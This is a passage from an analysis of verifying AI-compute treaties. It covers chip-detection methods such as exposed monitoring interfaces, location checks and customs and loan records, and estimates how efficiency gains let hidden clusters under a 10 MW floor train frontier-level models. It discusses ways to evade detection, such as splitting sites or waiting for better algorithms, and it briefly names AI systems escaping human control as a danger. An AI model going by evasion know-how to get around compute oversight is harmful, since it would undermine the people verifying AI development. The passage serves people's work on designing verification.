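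Lava's method is unsuited to searching a whole country. It found just over 12,000 chips worldwide, while Nvidia says tens of millions are in service, so it detected perhaps one in a thousand or fewer. It found only chips whose owners had left their monitoring open, so the sample leaves out careful owners. Lava also advises operators to let only authorized systems read the monitoring tool, and if they follow that advice, this trace will become rarer.

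Most servers also contain a small separate processor that lets technicians switch the machine on or repair it remotely, and this processor can be visible in the same way. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that Lava found 36,872 of these processors open to the internet. The count covers all kinds of servers and doesn't show how many contain AI chips, but it does confirm that a single machine can be visible online whatever the size of its site.

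The identifiers may be the most valuable part of Lava's discovery. With a chip register like the one in the draft treaty, a verifier could look up each of the 32 numbers and see who was supposed to have that chip.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check based on reply times could reduce Lava's uncertainty about where the chips are, although a slow reply would be inconclusive. The check applies to one chip at a time, so it works as well for eight chips as for 100,000.

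Checking a server's location by signal delay works less well over short distances. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is about 25 km from central Singapore, and light covers the round trip in less than 0.2 milliseconds. Delays in ordinary network equipment can easily be longer than that. A location check could therefore expose a server that had gone from Singapore to Shanghai, but probably not one that had crossed the strait to Malaysia or moved to another building in the same city. It cannot detect misuse of a server that has not moved.

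Location checks are not yet in general use. Nvidia has confirmed it is working on a tool to locate its chips, but Tom's Hardware wrote in October 2026 that the company had not yet released it. *5G CATS* describes Nvidia's optional monitoring software as already available, so the two accounts either conflict or refer to different products.

China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to CNews' *Трамп заваливает Китай дырявыми ИИ-ускорителями с функциями отслеживания и удаленной блокировки* (2025). Nvidia was about to resume sales there, and the regulator made clear that it would treat such features as a threat to national security. Its suspicion is not evidence that the H20 has them, but the dispute shows why a location check may need the agreement of the country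 where the chips are, particularly if its government can tell companies not to buy them.

### Orders, shipments and messages

A small diversion leaves almost no trace in heat, buildings or electricity use. It is more likely to leave one in business records, because somebody usually has to order, ship and pay for even one server.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and would fill seven servers. They were bought as part of much larger contracts, some worth millions of dollars, so the amounts alone would not have revealed them.

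C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is close to the $264,108 per unit in the suspicious "storage chassis" shipment to Shanghai, a price that fits one AI server. If each shipment held about one server, customs data can expose diversions that small, which no method based on heat or power has done.

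Loan documents can be just as precise. According to The Straits Times, the filing that led Bloomberg's reporters to the Shanghai data center identified a single rack by its serial number. But IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* notes that the latest filings list only equipment that companies pledged against loans. An owner who paid in cash would not appear in them. The legal status of pledged equipment may also be unclear. Another company at the site, Shanghai Longjie, disclosed servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips, and it is not known whether the United States had approved their shipment.

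People who arrange a diversion also have to talk to one another. Fortune (2026) describes court records in which American authorities accuse three people of conspiring to smuggle chips. In one of more than a dozen message exchanges in the records, a suspect allegedly told another to remove all references to China, then wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". As of the May 2026 report, the government had not yet decided on formal charges. Messages like these can expose a deal of any size, but investigators normally need to have a suspect first.

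All of these cases were detected, so they don't show how many small diversions went unnoticed. Most also involve chips that changed hands, which leaves more business records than misuse in place. If the user rents the server, the cloud company's billing system will show the customer, the type of chip and the hours of use, and Ansari's hardware paper rates such records as usable for monitoring now. But a company that runs a forbidden job on a server it bought lawfully creates no billing record of this kind, and no new invoice, shipment or loan. Without trusted monitoring on the chips, the evidence would have to come from the company's internal logs or its staff.

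## How efficiency gains move the threshold of detection

A detection floor of ten megawatts limits how much power a hidden cluster can draw, but the amount of computing that ten megawatts can support grows every year. Manufacturers make more efficient chips, and researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both trends to make treaty limits harder to maintain, and write that their pace determines how long current enforcement measures will stay viable.

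### What ten megawatts can train

The largest training run that fits under the floor is

floor in watts × FLOP per second per watt × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Ten megawatts can supply about 10,000 H100s at 1 kW each, including each chip's share of the server. At the 16-bit speed that most training uses, this comes to 0.99 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 a higher figure, 1.4 × 10¹², which fits the 700 W of the chip alone. If the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, they do

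10,000,000 × 0.99 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about 1.6 times Patel and Nishball's estimate for GPT-4, so the cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in 63 days. On the more cautious assumption that the servers draw their rated power, and with the usual allowance for networking, ten megawatts supply only about 6,900 H100s. These do 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, still slightly more than GPT-4 needed.

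In January 2019, a 10 MW AI supercomputer would have been close to the largest by power capacity. According to Epoch AI, the largest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 13 MW.

The size of the hidden run is proportional to the detection floor, and there is little evidence that the floor is exactly 10 MW. If it is 5 MW, the hidden run would be half as large. At 1 MW, the run would be 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still more than three times the amount that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban.

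An owner with several sites can keep each one below the detection threshold. By Epoch AI's rough rule for the efficiency lost in distributed training, 28 sites of 10 MW each could together perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, matching Grok 4's training run. But the owner would need 280,000 H100s, which a chip register would be more likely to expose.

### More computing per megawatt

Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed amount of power supports about twice as much computing after two years. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate, 60 percent a year. They point out that the largest data centers will still need a lot of power, while small groups of chips will become even harder to detect.

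Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the trend. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the site at 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or about 8,400 H100e per 10 MW. For July 2028 it projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, or about 22,900 per 10 MW.

These averages understate what a new facility could hold, because they include the chips in the older buildings. Each building adds 79 MW, so the increase from one total to the next is the new building's computing capacity.

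| Omaha building | In operation | H100e added | H100e per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,100 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 6,100 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 14,100 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 38,500 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 50,800 |

The last row matters for treaties because Anthony Aguirre's proposed ban starts at about 50,000 H100s, a size Koopmanschap and Barten consider findable. With chips like those projected for Building 5, a facility with the same computing power would need only about 10 MW.

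The projection is much less certain than the first three rows. Construction of Buildings 4 and 5 had not started in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them mainly because Google has cleared enough land. The projection also assumes that computing capacity per watt will grow by nearly 90 percent a year from Building 3 to Building 5, up from about 60 percent a year from Building 1 to Building 3. If it grew by only 40 percent a year, a new 10 MW facility in July 2028 would hold about 28,000 H100e, still twice as many as in 2026.

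How much a hidden cluster benefits from efficiency gains depends on which chips its owner can get. Nvidia's chips at Eagle Mountain provide about 11,400 H100e per 10 MW, while Huawei's at Horinger provide about 4,800. An owner who diverted H100s in 2024 and cannot get newer chips does not benefit.

### Less compute for the same model

The owner of old chips can still use better training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. To express a hidden run in terms of an earlier year's methods, multiply its compute by the efficiency gained since then:

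effective compute = actual compute × (yearly gain)^years.

If efficiency triples each year, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to about 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 3 × 10²⁶ after two.

Nobody knows the yearly efficiency gain with much confidence. Scher and Thiergart use a factor of about 3, taken from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

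*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a central estimate of about 6. The researchers combined the results of many tests into one capability score for each model. They then looked at families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute, to see how much compute alone improves the score. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, better algorithms and data accounted for a further rise of 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in compute is therefore

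exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This calculation is based on three families of four models each. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a yearly gain of a factor of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. A variant that follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest scores gives about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. It measures *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several capability levels, the study identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 60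 on a weighted average of the lines. For the following year, MIRI expects a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

A high rate could mean that the earliest models at each capability level were wasteful. Readers raised this objection about models such as Grok 3 in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The author replied that the capability levels without these models still give factors of 16 to 26. This answers part of the objection, but each line depends on only a few models, and many of the compute figures are estimates.

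Epoch AI's essay on software progress reviews this literature and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and they may tune models to do well on the tests used to measure capability. The essay's best guess is a gain of about 10 times per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. It argues that much of this gain probably comes from better data, for example through *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

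Researchers measuring new algorithms treat distillation as a distortion, because the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute spent on the larger model. A verifier should count the gains from distillation, since the owner of a hidden cluster could also distill someone else's model. Catch-up rates therefore fit an owner with access to strong models and published research, while the slower rates better fit one who has to develop new methods alone.

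### When a run like Grok 4's fits

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 14.6 times what ten megawatts of H100s can do in 100 days. The time until an equally capable model needs no more than the hidden cluster can supply is

ln 14.6 ÷ ln (yearly gain).

The last column of the table assumes that the owner also gets new chips that are 40 percent more efficient each year. The first row uses an estimate for training runs that stay small. The next part of this section explains that estimate.

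| Yearly gain from better methods | Source of the rate | Time with the same chips | Time with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Small, fixed training budget | 50 months | 33 months |
| 3 | Older estimate for pre-training | 29 months | 22 months |
| 6 | Combined test scores | 18 months | 15 months |
| 10 | Best guess, including post-training | 14 months | 12 months |
| 16 | Catch-up, median | 12 months | 10 months |
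| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average | 8 months | 7 months |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If better methods make training 10 or more times as efficient each year, the training run for a model as good as Grok 4 should fit under the detection floor by late 2026. If the yearly gain is a factor of 3, the run fits under the floor in December 2027 with the same chips or May 2027 with new ones. At the bottom of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better methods never bring the run under the floor, and better chips alone take eight years.

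The owner could also start immediately and run the cluster for longer. Ten megawatts of H100s would need four years to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, it would be quicker to wait 29 months and then train for 100 days. A four-year run would also give investigators much more time to find the site.

Grok 4 may be a poor measure of how much compute this level of capability requires. According to Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. The essay says this probably doesn't reflect real software progress in a single month, but GPT-5 suggests that 10²⁶ FLOP was already enough in 2025. With OpenAI's methods and data, a 10 MW cluster could have supplied that much in less than ten months.

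### Whether small clusters gain as much

Except in the first row, the times in the table are based on the assumption that better methods help a hidden cluster as much as they help the largest developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 over a decade. Most of the gap comes from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of compute.

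*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, applies this result to limits on training. As training runs grew from 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved by a factor of about 21,400. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved by a factor of only 155. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, which gives the yearly gain of 1.9 in the table. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training compute would be more effective than the treaty's drafters assumed with their yearly gain of 3.

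This should reassure a verifier, but it is hard to tell how much. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 34 million times less than a 10 MW cluster can do in 100 days. A run under the floor is therefore large enough to benefit from many methods that make little difference in small experiments. But the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the switch to transformers. Without another invention that brings a similar gain, progress at a fixed amount of compute could be slower than the rate in the table's first row.

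Forethought also considers agreements that, like the *AI 2040* plan, let declared projects grow while restricting new algorithms. It expects such restrictions to work poorly, because methods that help more at larger scale become easier to notice as runs grow. Any methods that leaked from the declared projects would also help hidden clusters.

### Fixed capability or relative advantage

Whether efficiency gains make detection less useful depends on what the verifier is worried about. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of these gains. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that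 a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also improve and can stay ahead. The paper's model measures budgets in dollars, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed number of megawatts.

If a capability is dangerous no matter how good everyone else's models are, the access effect matters most, and the compute threshold for danger falls every year. This applies to help with biological weapons and to AI systems that escape human control. With biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues think even a much better model may not protect the victims. Scher and Thiergart apply the same reasoning to treaties. They argue that monitoring must cover more and more compute, or start with a wide scope, to detect training to a given capability level.

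Better methods also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. If a dangerous model is already available to copy, running it does not take ten megawatts, and one server may be enough.

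A hidden cluster looks much less threatening if the danger lies in being ahead of others. This reasoning applies to contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, and a military or economic race between states is similar. It applies partly to cyberattacks, because defenders with better models could find and repair weaknesses before attackers with worse models exploit them, provided the defenders use the time they have.

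Growth at the frontier supports this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, while the computing power that fits under a fixed power limit grows about 1.4-fold. If everyone has the same methods, the frontier's compute lead over a power-limited site grows about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* likewise finds that demand for compute is growing faster than hardware efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

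The lead in capability is smaller than the lead in compute. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, Grok 4 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With a fifteenth of Grok 4's compute and the same methods, a hidden cluster would lose about

0.168 × ln 14.6 ≈ 0.45 points.

The hidden cluster's model would score about 2.06, close to GPT-4.5. The leading models improve by about 0.55 points a year. With a fixed amount of compute, better methods would add about 0.3 points a year, and new chips under the same power limit would add another 0.06. The cluster would therefore fall about 0.2 points further behind the leading models each year, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But the estimate of 0.3 has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and at the upper end the cluster would keep pace with the leading models.

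The access effect and the performance effect can operate at once. With a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, plus new chips every year, a run like Grok 4's falls below the detection floor in 15 months. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a leading run from two years later would take about two and a half years to do the same. Each dangerous capability would eventually reach hidden clusters, but governments would have longer to prepare. Pilz and colleagues recommend using this period to evaluate new capabilities and build defenses.

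The relative-advantage argument is weaker under a strict treaty, because declared projects can stay ahead only if the treaty lets them grow. In 100 days, a hidden 10 MW cluster could do 34 times as much training as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, so its owner might have the most capable new model in the world. Compute growth could also slow without a treaty. Epoch AI's essay says that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Such progress would help an owner whose compute is fixed.

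The same disagreement applies to the European Union's AI Act. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the Act's threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising it makes sense if the law is meant to cover the leading models of the day, but if the law is meant to cover models with a particular dangerous capability, better training methods are a reason to lower it.

### Liquid cooling, sensors and image analysis

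Newer chips may be easier to detect in one respect, because the densest racks need liquid cooling. Scher and Thiergart accept that liquid-cooling equipment might be distinctive, but they expect some powerful chips to still work with air cooling, as some H100s do. They also think a state could easily hide the difference in cooling equipment.

Neither claim is based on a test. An analyst would have to show that liquid-cooled sites of 1 to 10 MW look different from other buildings, since their outdoor equipment may still be ordinary chillers. Denser racks also let a cluster fit into a smaller building. A 10 MW cluster needs about 250 racks of H100 servers at 41 kW each, but no more than 100 racks at 100 kW each.

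Purchases may be a better clue to a hidden cluster than appearance. Liquid-cooling parts for AI racks have fewer other uses than chillers, which buildings such as hospitals also need, so an unexplained order could point to one. But there is little evidence on how many companies supply these parts or how well their sales records would reveal a hidden buyer. Tracking these orders also would not expose clusters of older air-cooled chips.

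Better sensors could lower the detection threshold. Ansari writes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. SatVu's thermal image of the Texas bitcoin mine partly supports this, but only for a large site at a known location. Ansari adds that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from its power use.

Automated image analysis would help mainly by making it cheaper to examine many buildings. In the best open test so far, Joshua Clymer's classifier missed all four data centers below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether such failures reflect the limits of current methods or a more basic limit on what can be detected. A program that also compared a building's chillers with its floor area might do better at 1 MW, though probably not at 100 kW.

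A lower detection floor would give verifiers more time. If chips improve by 40 percent a year and better methods add a threefold gain each year, reducing the floor from 10 MW to 1 MW would add about 19 months before a given model fits under it. If better methods instead add a sixfold gain each year, the delay would be about 13 months.

The detection floor would have to keep falling to stop hidden clusters from becoming more capable. Even at the slower of these rates, it would have to drop from 10 MW to 2.4 MW after one year, about 570 kW after two, and 100 kW after a little more than three. A 100 kW cluster could use the same air conditioners as an ordinary shop.
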